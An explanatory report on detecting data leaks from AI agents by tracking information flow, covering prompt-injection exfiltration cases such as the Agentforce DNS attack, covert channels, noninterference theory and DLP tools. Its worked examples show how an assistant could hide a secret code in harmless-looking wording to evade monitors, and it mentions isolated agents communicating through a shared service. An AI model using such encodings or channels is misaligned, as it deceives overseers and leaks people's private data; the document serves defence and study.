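# Detecting data leaks from AI systems by tracking where information flows

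## How data can leave an AI system

Many organisations let AI systems read email, customer records and internal documents, and let the same systems send messages, fetch web pages and publish files. A system with both kinds of access can leak private information, by mistake or on purpose, to someone who has no right to it. Usually, an overseer (a person or program responsible for checking the system) inspects outgoing text for sensitive information before it is sent. Inspection fails when the text carries private information but looks harmless. An overseer can instead ignore the wording and check where the data behind a message came from and where the message is going.

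### The model and the agent loop

A large language model is a program that takes text and continues it. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model's context is all the text it has received or written so far in a task, and every model has a maximum context length.

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, for example to send an email or run a command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call,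 the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final reply and the loop stops.

The prompt grows as the loop runs because it keeps earlier turns of the conversation and the contents of files the agent has opened. A file opened at the third step is still there when the agent writes an email at the fortieth. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves the gist of the conversation. Private data can therefore remain after the text in which it first appeared has been removed.

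*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) divides tools into those that retrieve information, such as search, and those that change something, such as sending an email. A source is a place from which sensitive or untrusted data enters the system, usually through a retrieval tool. But retrieval tools can also leak data, because fetching a web page sends a request to a server that somebody else runs.

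### Output channels

An output channel is anything an outsider can observe that the system affects. Bolin points out that an agent's output "is not limited to the assistant message", since the main product of a programming agent is often the code it changes. The main channels are these:

- The reply, which is the text that the user or recipient reads.
- Links and images inside the reply. Microsoft (2025) describes leaks through both. A web address can contain data, and the server at that address receives it when someone follows the link. With an image, the browser makes the request by itself as soon as the reply appears on screen.
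- Tool arguments, the values that the agent fills in when it calls a tool: the recipient and body of an email, or the words of a search.
- Web requests, which show the receiving server what the agent wanted and when.
- Files, including code, documents and logs that other people can open.
- The order and timing of actions. Microsoft gives the smallest possible case: an attacker who can see whether the agent called a certain tool learns one bit from the fact that it did or did not.

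Microsoft calls that last case a covert channel, a means of passing information that nobody built for communication. Timing and other traffic patterns can reveal what agents are doing even when the content is encrypted. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic between teams of agents and the model they were using. A classifier used only the size, direction and timing of the packets to identify which of ten categories the agents' task belonged to, with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The conditions favoured the observer, because all the agents ran the same small model on a local machine and the classifier had learned from labelled examples of all ten categories. The classifier also identified only the kind of work, such as contract analysis or bug fixing, and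 not its content.

Checking only the final output misses many leaks between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, looking for private data that the task did not require. Such data appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs, and in 68.9% when messages between agents and their shared memory were also counted. An audit of final outputs alone would therefore have missed the leaks in 41.7% of runs, where private data appeared only in these internal channels. A single agent doing the whole job leaked more often in its final output (43.2%), so splitting up the work reduced leaks there but spread private data further inside the system. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation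 that leaked nothing.

These figures need some discounting because the models date from 2024 and the researchers count an unnecessary message between two agents as a violation even if no outsider sees it. Under the narrower definition of a leak, the 68.9% measures exposure, meaning how often private data reached places from which it could later leak.

### Four causes of a leak

The same channel can carry data out for quite different reasons, and a defence that works against one cause may do nothing against another.

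Sometimes a model leaks data by mistake, with no attacker involved. Glow's *PixelLeak*, an investigation published in September 2026, found more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations who had asked coding agents to show that a visual change worked. GitHub accepts images for code review only through a web browser, and the agents worked from a command line, so they put the screenshots in public repositories where reviewers could see them. Some of the images showed customers' billing records. In 93% of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's own account, which their employer's security team did not monitor. Glow also warns that leak scanners check text but not images.

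Nobody was hiding anything in these cases. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which Glow reproduced the behaviour, and the agent openly wrote that it had created a new public repository for the pictures. A rule against sending images from private projects to public places would have stopped it, and nobody would have needed to judge what the images showed.

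In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them. Willison, who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that this works because the user's instructions and words from a stranger's web page end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with real authority that an outsider can talk into misusing it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the agency also thinks the problem may never be completely mitigated. Vendors sell filters that look for planted instructions, often claiming to catch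 about 95% of attacks, but Willison says that 95% is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep rephrasing. The attacker also chooses the output channel and the form in which the data travels.

A model might also act against its overseers without instructions from anyone. Kim and colleagues sort attackers into three classes by their access to the agent, and in all three the attacker is someone other than the model. If the model is the adversary, a filter for planted instructions won't catch it because there are none. The model chooses what to send and how to disguise it, and it may behave well whenever it expects a check. Research on AI control starts from this case and designs safeguards for models that may not be trustworthy.

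The last cause is a compromised server. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, a server sends the model's text as a stream of events, and software on the user's machine acts on them. An intruder who controls the server can alter the text after the model has produced it. Neither better training nor close study of the model's reasoning would help, because the model may have worked correctly. Running the model again and comparing the results could help. Kim and colleagues regard attackers with access to an agent's internal components as the most severe threat and the least practical. Their examples are tampering with the agent's model or memory, and tampering with the output is similar.

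### The lethal trifecta

Attackers can use prompt injection to steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Each capability is ordinary, and a single tool can supply more than one. For example, an agent that can read and send email has all three, because an inbox holds private data and any stranger can add text to it by sending a message.

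Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such leaks between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed nearly all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system rather than by making the model harder to mislead. People who connect tools from different suppliers have no vendor to make these fixes for them, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination.

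The trifecta is a test for theft by prompt injection, not for leaks in general. Glow's coding agents needed only two of the three capabilities to leak data, access to private screenshots and a public place to put them. A model working against its overseers would not need exposure to untrusted content to leak data either.

Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents that work on customer records, had all three. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports on weaknesses that the security company Zenity disclosed on 24 September 2026. Companies that use Salesforce can put an enquiry form on their public website, and whatever a visitor types goes straight into the customer database. Zenity's researchers showed that instructions planted there could take over an agent when it later processed the record during routine work. The agent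 then looked up other customers' details. In their demonstration, the researchers asked for company names and deal sizes.

The data left through DNS lookups, the queries a computer sends to find the numerical address for a website's name. This technique bypassed a Salesforce control meant to stop leaks through outbound links. Nobody at the target company had to click anything, and an overseer who checked only the wording of the agent's reply would have missed the leak. Zenity reported the weaknesses in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more chains of weaknesses, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, that also need no click.

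### A six-digit code and three summaries

An invented example makes it easier to compare defences. During a task, an assistant reads a file containing a confidential six-digit code, 482915, which stays in its context. It must then send a short project summary to an outside partner, who is allowed to know about the project but not the code.

There are 1,000,000 possible codes, from 000000 to 999999. One bit is the information that settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Since log₂ 1,000,000 is 19.9, a complete leak of the code amounts to about 20 bits. Suppose the assistant sends this:

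> The project is on track. Testing finishes in March, and your team can start its review in April.

The assistant would have written the same words whatever the code was, so the partner learns nothing about it. Now suppose it sends this instead:

> Four sites are live and eight more will follow. Two suppliers replied within nine days, and one asked for five extra weeks.

The number words, in order, are four, eight, two, nine, one, five. They contain all 20 bits of the code, but a scanner that looks for six digits in a row misses them. A suspicious reader might spot the pattern but could not be certain from the text alone, because the project might have four live sites and two prompt suppliers, and the match could be a coincidence.

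The third summary reads:

> The project is on track. Testing finishes in March, and your team can start its review in April.

This summary is identical to the first, but this time the assistant chose its wording by a rule. It writes "on track" if the code is odd and "on schedule" if it is even. A partner who knows the rule learns that the code is odd, and this one bit of information cuts the possible codes from 1,000,000 to 500,000. Twenty independent two-way choices, in one long summary or across several short ones, allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which is enough to identify any code.

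The first and third summaries have the same words, so no reader can tell them apart from the text alone. They differ in whether the code influenced those words, and an overseer can learn that only from how the assistant produced the message. The third summary is also unlikely to occur by accident, because the partner has to know the rule. Planted instructions could supply the rule, or a model and an accomplice could share one. An intruder on the server could also impose a rule by swapping a phrase after the model had finished writing.

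## What it means for information to flow

Information flows from an input to an output when the output depends on the input, so that anyone who sees the output learns something about the input. The output doesn't have to resemble the input. For example, an assistant that follows the odd-or-even rule reveals one bit of the code without writing a digit. If an assistant that has never seen the code happens to write 482915 as an invoice number, it reveals nothing about the code, because the number it wrote doesn't depend on the code.

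Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate information flow with the number 99. Storing the constant 99 in a variable gives the variable no information about anything else. If a secret also happens to equal 99, a rule against leaks should restrict copying from the secret, not the number itself. A scanner that searches outgoing text for secrets instead restricts the number wherever it appears.

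### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer turned this idea into a definition, which they called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what is later visible to the other. The original test requires that, for any run of the system, deleting every command from people with access to secrets leaves the outputs that everyone else sees unchanged.

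Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, set out this version and several later ones, including one that compares two runs of the same program. In a simplified form, let p stand for the public inputs, s for the secret ones, and O(p, s) for everything an outsider observes. The program satisfies noninterference if

O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′.

In words, changing only the secret must not change what the outsider sees. In the project summary example, s is the six-digit code and p is everything else in the assistant's context. The harmless summary passes because the assistant would write it for any of the million codes. The summary that spells out the digits as number words fails for any two different codes. The odd-or-even rule gives the same text for 482915 and 482917, but it fails because it gives different text for 482915 and 482916.

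The definition rules out only leaks through what it lists as visible to an outsider. Clarkson and Schneider point out that some versions ignore whether a program ever finishes, and so permit leaks through whether it does. An agent that never replied when the secret code was an odd number would satisfy these versions.

Language models need a further change, because they usually choose tokens partly at random. The same prompt can yield different outputs, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note, so two runs may differ even when the secret had no effect. Comparing the sets of possible outputs does not solve this. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so an outsider who considers only what is possible can rule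 nothing out. But if the system picks each of its three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times in three. Probabilistic noninterference closes the gap by requiring equal probabilities:

Pr[O = o | p, s] = Pr[O = o | p, s′] for every output o, every p and every pair s, s′.

### Explicit flows, implicit flows and covert channels

In an explicit flow, a program places the data, or something computed from it, in the output:

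```
y := x
send y
```

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a corresponding case for agents, an attack on ChatGPT's desktop app that sent out users' conversations inside the web addresses of images. The summary that writes the code as number words is also an explicit flow, because the assistant computes those words from the code.

In an implicit flow, the data decides which action the program takes, and the action reveals the data. Denning and Denning give this example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

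```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

The variable y always ends up equal to x, even though neither line copies x into y. When x is 1, y reveals x because the program skips the assignment in the second line. A monitor that checked only the actions a program takes would miss that case.

Suppose an agent has instructions to read a patient's test result and book a specialist if it is positive. The specialist's office learns the result from the booking without seeing the report. Anyone who knows the instructions and sees no booking learns that the result was negative. The odd-or-even rule works the same way, because the assistant uses the code to choose between two phrases without copying either from it.

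A covert channel can be as simple as a delay:

```
if x = 1 then wait one second
send "done"
```

The recipient always gets the same word, but the delay reveals x. This flow is implicit because of how the secret affects what happens, and covert because of the medium that carries the effect to the outsider.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, introduced the term while studying how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data back to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the route they take:

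- Storage that the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which the owner must see. A suitably restricted form of bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits.
- Covert channels, "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how fast the rest of the system runs.

Noise does not close a covert channel. Lampson notes that, with a suitable encoding, any nonzero effect can carry a message, though perhaps very slowly. He also explains that leaks are harder to catch than errors because a customer can show wrong answers to the supplier, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

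*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a recent incident at OpenAI in which agents communicated through a channel of this kind. The agents were in internal training and evaluation runs and were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. In Lampson's scheme, the service counts as storage because one run could write what another could read. But it wasn't built for the runs to exchange messages, and current usage generally applies the term "covert channel" to such storage too.

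### Measuring a leak in bits

Noninterference allows no leak at all, and few useful systems meet that standard. Even a login page that rejects a wrong password reveals that the guess was wrong. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, presents ways to measure how much a program leaks. They all start from the same equation:

initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty.

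The older approach measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. For a secret S whose possible values s have probabilities p(s), the entropy is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). For the six-digit code, that is 19.93 bits. Writing H(S|O) for the average entropy that remains after someone sees the output O, the leak is the mutual information between the two:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S|O).

If the output reveals the last digit of the code, 100,000 codes remain possible. Their entropy is log₂ 100,000 = 16.61 bits, so 3.32 bits have leaked. If it reveals only whether the code is even, 18.93 bits remain, so exactly 1 bit has leaked.

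Mutual information is an average, and an average can hide a serious risk. In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed to measure the chance that an adversary guesses the secret in one try. Before any output, the best guess is the most likely value, so the chance is V(S) = max p(s). After the output it is V(S|O), which averages the chance of the best guess over all the outputs that might appear. The min-entropy leakage is the increase, in bits:

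L = log₂ (V(S|O) / V(S)).

When every secret is equally likely and the program uses no randomness, this equals log₂ of the number of different outputs the program can produce. Revealing the last digit allows ten outputs and leaks log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Revealing whether the code is even allows two outputs and leaks 1 bit. The two measures agree in these cases. They come apart for an assistant that sends the whole code if it ends in 0 and otherwise sends nothing, which is a version of an example Smith used:

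| What the outsider learns | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Chance of guessing the code in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the code | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Whether the code is even | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 in 500,000 |
| The last digit | 3.32 | 3.32 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The whole code if it ends in 0, otherwise only that it does not | 2.13 | 16.61 | about 1 in 10 |

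Measured by mutual information, the last assistant leaks less than one that reveals the last digit, but it makes a correct guess about 10,000 times more likely. Min-entropy leakage is therefore the better measure for a single valuable secret such as a password, while mutual information is better for measuring the average amount of data that escapes over many messages. Both require probabilities for the secret and for each output given the secret. These are known in the invented example, but for a real agent somebody has to estimate them.

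### Why one text cannot settle the question

These definitions all compare what a system does under different secrets. An overseer who inspects one outgoing message has nothing to compare it with, and that is the basis of the main argument against judging leaks by their words:

1. An assistant can produce the same text with or without any dependence on a secret.
2. Whether a secret flowed depends on what the assistant would have written in other possible runs.
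3. A monitor that sees one text sees only part of one run.

Therefore a monitor that sees only one text cannot, in general, decide whether a secret flowed.

The two identical project summaries establish premise 1, since one followed the odd-or-even rule and the other did not.

Premise 2 comes from security theory. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce "do not send anything after reading a file", because a single run can show the violation. It cannot exactly enforce "no information flows from x to y", because whether information flows in a given run depends partly on whether the value of y varies with x across other possible runs.

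Clarkson and Schneider coined the term hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. They argue that information flow lies in correlations "between (not within) executions". Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and could not be checked against runs one at a time. They call this pattern suggestive but do not prove it in general, because there is no universally accepted definition of an information-flow policy. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) still starts from the need to compare runs.

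The system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit shows why a cleverer monitor would not help. Clarkson and Schneider compare it with a leaky system that always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the leaky system is also a possible run of the first system, so a monitor that checks each run separately and allows every run of the first must also allow every run of the leaky one. The same reasoning applies if the first system outputs the result of a coin toss, which leaks nothing under any of the definitions.

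For premise 3, a monitor that reads outgoing messages has no access to the context or the steps that led to them. Even a complete record of one run would not be enough to tell whether information flowed from A to B. Rushby (2001) explains in *Security Requirements Specifications* that this also requires knowing whether another run, with A absent, would look the same to B.

The argument leaves room for defences, because a real monitor may know more than one text, or may not need an exact answer.

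### When the monitor knows the secret

A monitor that holds a copy of the code can search a message for it. A random six-digit number has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the code, so a match is strong evidence that the code flowed into the message. It isn't proof, because the number might be an invoice number that happens to match.

A match with the secret is weaker evidence of a leak when the monitor tries more ways of decoding each message. If it tries 1,000 ways, and each yields one six-digit candidate for the secret code, an innocent message will match about once in a thousand. The evidence is even weaker when only part of the secret leaks. An innocent digit matches the last digit of the code one time in ten, and if the choice between two phrases can signal whether the code is odd or even, an innocent choice matches half the time.

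Knowing the secret therefore helps most when a long secret leaks in full and in a form the monitor checks for. Data loss prevention tools rely on this when they compare outgoing files with records of known sensitive data. The objection defeats the argument in those cases, but it has little force when only part of the secret leaks or when the secret is written in a private code.

### When the monitor knows what is normal

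A monitor that doesn't know the secret might still know how often an honest assistant would write each possible message. For example, six number words in a short summary may be rare enough to justify a closer look. An overseer who has the language model and its context can calculate the probability of a text, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

This check can miss the odd-or-even rule. Suppose an honest assistant would write "on track" and "on schedule" equally often. Half of all codes are odd, so across many codes the rule also produces each phrase half the time. The only difference is that the phrase now depends on the code. An overseer could detect this pattern by comparing many messages with the codes behind them, but not from a single message.

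Repetition can reveal a crude rule. If the assistant follows the rule in 20 summaries while the code stays the same, it writes "on track" 20 times in a row. An honest assistant choosing at random would do that about once in a million. An assistant that reveals a different bit of the code in each summary avoids this particular pattern.

Knowing what a model's output normally looks like supports two kinds of defence. One limits how much information anyone can hide in generated text. In the other, inference verification, an overseer re-runs the model to check whether it could have produced the text. This can expose an intruder who changed the words after the model wrote them, but not a rule for hiding information that the model itself follows, because the re-run model would follow it too.

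### When the monitor can compare runs

An overseer can also get around premise 3 by obtaining more runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if every violation of it shows up in a set of at most k runs. They prove that an overseer can check such a requirement by running k copies of the system side by side and treating them as one larger system. Two copies are enough to check noninterference in a program that uses no randomness. The overseer gives both copies the same public inputs but different secrets, and checks that their outputs agree.

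For the assistant, this means re-running the task with an invented code in place of 482915 and everything else the same, including the random numbers used to choose tokens. The overseer then compares the summaries. If they differ, the code influenced the text. Matching summaries don't rule out influence, because a random replacement is odd half the time, as 482915 is, and the odd-or-even rule then gives the same phrase. Ten independent replacements would all fail to reveal the rule about once in a thousand. If the overseer cannot hold the random numbers fixed, the summaries may differ by chance, and the overseer needs many samples of each version to tell whether the probabilities differ.

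Replacing the code in an assistant's file with a different code of the same form is a cleaner test than removing it. Rushby compares information flow to counterfactual statements, such as "if you hadn't been driving so fast, you would not have crashed". Removing one fact from a situation often forces other changes, and those changes may cause the difference in outcome. For example, an assistant whose file has lost its code might mention that the file looks incomplete, even though it would never have leaked the code.

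This approach does not work at all for some policies on unpredictable systems. These policies require every run to have a suitable counterpart among the system's other possible runs. No finite number of observations can show that a counterpart does not exist, because it may not have appeared yet.

Schneider notes that the limit on monitors also doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program's code, such as compilers and theorem provers, because they can reason about all possible runs without executing the program. Such analysis works less well for agents. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it effectively creates new programs as it works.

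### When the monitor blocks more than it needs to

The argument rules out a monitor that stops every leak and nothing else, but an overseer could still stop every leak with a monitor that also stops many harmless messages. Schneider explains that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, one that a single run can break. Rushby calls such rules "shadows" of the real requirement.

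Schneider describes a monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, it blocks every attempt to send. This rule prevents any file from leaking through a message, as would a monitor that allowed nothing at all. But it would also stop the assistant in the example from sending its harmless summary after reading the file with the code.

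Some overblocking is unavoidable. Denning and Denning built a check that examines a program before it runs, and proved that it approves only secure programs. It also rejects some secure ones, such as this:

```
if x = 0 then
   if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

This program can never copy z into y, because x cannot be both zero and nonzero. The check rejects it anyway if the policy forbids a flow from z to y. Denning and Denning show that no procedure can give the exact answer for every program. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. They also cite a result by Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure runs of a program.

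Information-flow control, which allows or blocks actions according to labels on the data, tolerates some unnecessary restrictions. Agents face many of them because a language model mixes everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, a tracker can only assume that each output depends on every input and give it all their labels. After an agent reads a few documents, nearly everything it writes may be too restricted to send. Some designs reduce these restrictions by aiming for explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee that ignores implicit flows.

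Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for a customer who can tolerate some leakage: limit the capacity of the channel. The number of possible outputs limits how much can leak, however the assistant chooses among them. If the assistant can send only one of eight fixed messages, at a fixed time, each message can leak at most three bits. The overseer can apply this limit without knowing whether the assistant is leaking anything, but must also limit the number of messages, because seven would be enough to reveal the whole code.

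## Inspecting content at the exit with data loss prevention

Organisations that want to stop leaks often buy data loss prevention (DLP) software. It looks for sensitive data on employees' computers, in outgoing network traffic and in the online services where the organisation keeps its files. When it finds some, it can block the transfer, warn the user or alert a security team.

DLP software identifies sensitive data in several ways, and one rule can combine them. Pattern matching, exact matching, document fingerprints and trained classifiers all depend on the content. Sensitivity labels record somebody's earlier decision about the data, so they carry some information about its origin. Rules on sender, recipient and channel depend on where the data is going.

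### Patterns and checksums

The simplest rule describes a format, such as sixteen digits in a row. Plenty of harmless numbers have the same format, so the software may add a checksum, a calculation that every valid number passes and most other numbers fail. Payment cards use the Luhn check. It works like this for 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies publish for testing:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns six of the 5s into 10 and two of the 4s into 8.
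2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so each 10 becomes 1.
3. Add everything up. The doubled digits give 6 × 1 + 2 × 8 = 22, and the other digits give 6 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 38, for a total of 60.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10, as 60 is.

If the last digit were 5, the total would be 61 and the number would fail the Luhn check. One in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes, so a shop that emails 10,000 sixteen-digit order numbers a day would get about 1,000 false matches from the check alone. To reduce these, rules often also look for a nearby word such as "card" or "expiry".

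Even a perfect format check cannot show where a number came from. Cyberhaven, which sells DLP software, points out that a rule for the format of US Social Security numbers cannot distinguish a developer's invented test data from real customer records. The six-digit code in the running example is even harder to identify by format because it has no checksum, so a pattern rule would flag every six-digit invoice number.

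### Exact matching against stored records

Exact matching looks for particular values instead of a format. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a slightly different text gives an unrelated one. The organisation hashes its sensitive records, such as customers' account numbers, and gives the DLP tool only the hashes. The tool then picks out anything in an outgoing message that could be an account number, hashes it and checks whether the result matches a hash it was given.

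This method checks only content, but a match is still evidence of where the number came from, because the same number is in the customer database. The evidence gets weaker as the database grows. With 50,000 six-digit codes in the database, a random six-digit number has a one-in-twenty chance of matching one. Requiring the customer's surname to appear near the number removes most of these coincidental matches.

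The tool also has to remove formatting differences before hashing, since "482-915" and "482915" have different hashes. Hashing does little to protect short secrets. A thief who stole the list of hashes could hash all 1,000,000 six-digit codes and look for matches, unless the organisation had mixed a secret key into the calculation.

### Document fingerprints

Contracts and board papers have no fixed format and no short value to look up. For these, a DLP tool can cut each document into overlapping sequences of words, hash each sequence and store the hashes as a fingerprint. It then hashes outgoing text the same way and counts the matching hashes.

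Take this invented confidential paragraph:

> The board plans to close the Leeds factory in March and move its production to Poland, but staff will not learn this until February.

It has 24 words, so it contains 20 five-word sequences. The first is "The board plans to close", the second is "board plans to close the", and the last starts at the twentieth word. The score for an outgoing message is the share of these 20 sequences that the message contains.

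A message that pastes in the paragraph contains all 20, whatever else it includes. Now suppose someone changes four words:

> The board intends to close the Leeds plant in March and move its production to Poland, but employees will not know this until February.

Each changed word breaks every sequence that includes it, which can be as many as five. Only five sequences survive, all of them between "in March" and "Poland, but". A full paraphrase shares none:

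> The directors have decided that Leeds will shut in March. Poland takes over the work, and employees find out only a month beforehand.

Finally, consider a harmless public notice from the same company:

> The board plans to close the Leeds factory in August for two weeks of maintenance.

Its first nine words match the confidential paragraph, so it shares five sequences, exactly as many as the light edit.

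| Message | Shared sequences | Score | Result with a 50% threshold | Result with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 20 of 20 | 100% | Caught | Caught |
| Light edit | 5 of 20 | 25% | Missed | Caught |
| Full paraphrase | 0 of 20 | 0% | Missed | Missed |
| Harmless notice | 5 of 20 | 25% | Allowed | False alarm |

No threshold separates the light edit from the harmless notice. They would be easier to tell apart in a longer document, because a lightly edited copy of ten pages still contains long stretches of the original, and the tool can ignore stock phrases that appear in many documents. Length does not help the tool catch the paraphrase, which scores zero even though it reveals the whole plan.

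### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples of a category, such as contracts, medical notes or source code, and scores each new text by how closely it resembles them. It can catch a paraphrase because rewording a text does not change its subject. But it has no information about the particular secret. A classifier trained on confidential plans for factory closures would probably give a high score to a newspaper article about a closure that was already public knowledge, because the article covers the same subject as the plans even though anyone may read it.

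### Labels, recipients and channels

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A DLP rule can act on the label without reading the text, so it still works after the text is rewritten, as long as the label stays attached. But if somebody copies text out of the file, the copy won't have the label unless the software transfers it.

A label alone also does not stop people from uploading a document to another company's AI tool, Microsoft (2026) told a customer who asked. Blocking the upload requires a separate rule on the employee's computer. If the label's settings include encryption, however, the AI tool cannot read the uploaded file.

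Other rules depend on the sender, the recipient and the channel. For example, a rule might forbid attachments to personal email accounts, whatever the attachments contain. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, tested new Microsoft controls that block sharing with specified people and internet domains, and found that they were slow to take effect.

Rules like these work best when a recipient should receive nothing. But the outside partner in the running example is entitled to a project summary, and a rule that allows messages to the partner lets through the harmless summary as well as the one with the number words and the one that follows the odd-or-even rule. To do better, the overseer would need to know both where the message is going and whether the code affected it.

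### Detection after rewording, translation and encoding

Filters that match exact words can miss text that has been slightly changed. Research on a related problem showed this in language models, which sometimes memorise and repeat passages from their training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that perfectly prevented a model from repeating its training data word for word. The model still produced memorised passages in slightly altered form, in some cases without anyone trying to get around the filter.

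Comparing texts by meaning works better against rewording. Krishna and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They stored 15 million texts that a language model had written, had another model paraphrase some of them, and searched the store for the closest match in meaning. The search identified 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 1% of texts written by people. An organisation could compare its outgoing messages with its confidential documents in the same way.

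The experiment measured how well the method recognises AI-written text, though, and a company's outgoing mail would be a harder test. Many harmless messages have the same subject as a confidential document, so the false-positive rate could well be higher than 1%. Even at 1%, most alarms would be false when leaks are rare. Suppose a company sends 100,000 messages a day, ten of which paraphrase something confidential. A detector that catches 90% of leaks and flags 1% of harmless messages would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

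Translation and encoding defeat methods that match exact words. A French version of the Leeds paragraph shares no five-word sequence with the English one. An encoded account number has a different hash from the original, so exact matching fails unless the tool first recognises and reverses the encoding. Comparing meanings can still work on translated text if the software handles both languages, but it doesn't work on encrypted text, which can be read only with the key.

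### DLP for AI assistants

Microsoft sells DLP as part of Purview and has extended it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Most of the Copilot controls restrict what the assistant may read or search for, instead of examining the wording of its answers.

One control scans users' prompts for sensitive information types, such as passport numbers or terms that the organisation has defined. Microsoft describes two versions. In the stricter one, Copilot refuses to answer a prompt that contains sensitive information. In the other, it answers from internal data but does not search the web, so the sensitive text never reaches an outside search engine. Microsoft gives the example of a confidential merger with a code name. If an administrator adds the code name to the defined terms, Copilot rejects any prompt that includes it. The control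 would miss a question that described the merger without using the code name.

An administrator can also exclude files and emails with certain sensitivity labels from the material that Copilot uses for its answers. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) explains why this helps even when the user has permission to open the files. Suppose an analyst still has access to a library of board papers because somebody added a project group three years ago. A casual question about the latest quarter could then lead Copilot to summarize those papers. The rule prevents Copilot from processing them, although the analyst can still open them.

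*Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a third control, a setting that stops Copilot from using emails from outside the organisation. The setting removes exposure to untrusted content, one part of the lethal trifecta, without having to recognise planted instructions. Microsoft leaves it off by default.

These controls have gaps, many of which Microsoft lists in its own documentation:

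- DLP checks the text that a user types into a prompt but cannot scan a file that the user uploads with it.
- An excluded file can still appear among the sources that Copilot cites, and its title may be revealing.
- The label rule covers only emails sent since the start of 2025, and does not cover calendar invitations.
- A change to a policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

According to the documentation, the label rule also applies only to files in Microsoft's online storage. According to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), Microsoft scheduled the rule to cover all storage locations, including users' own computers, from April 2026. Microsoft ships the ready-made policy for prompts in simulation mode, which logs sensitive prompts but does not stop them.

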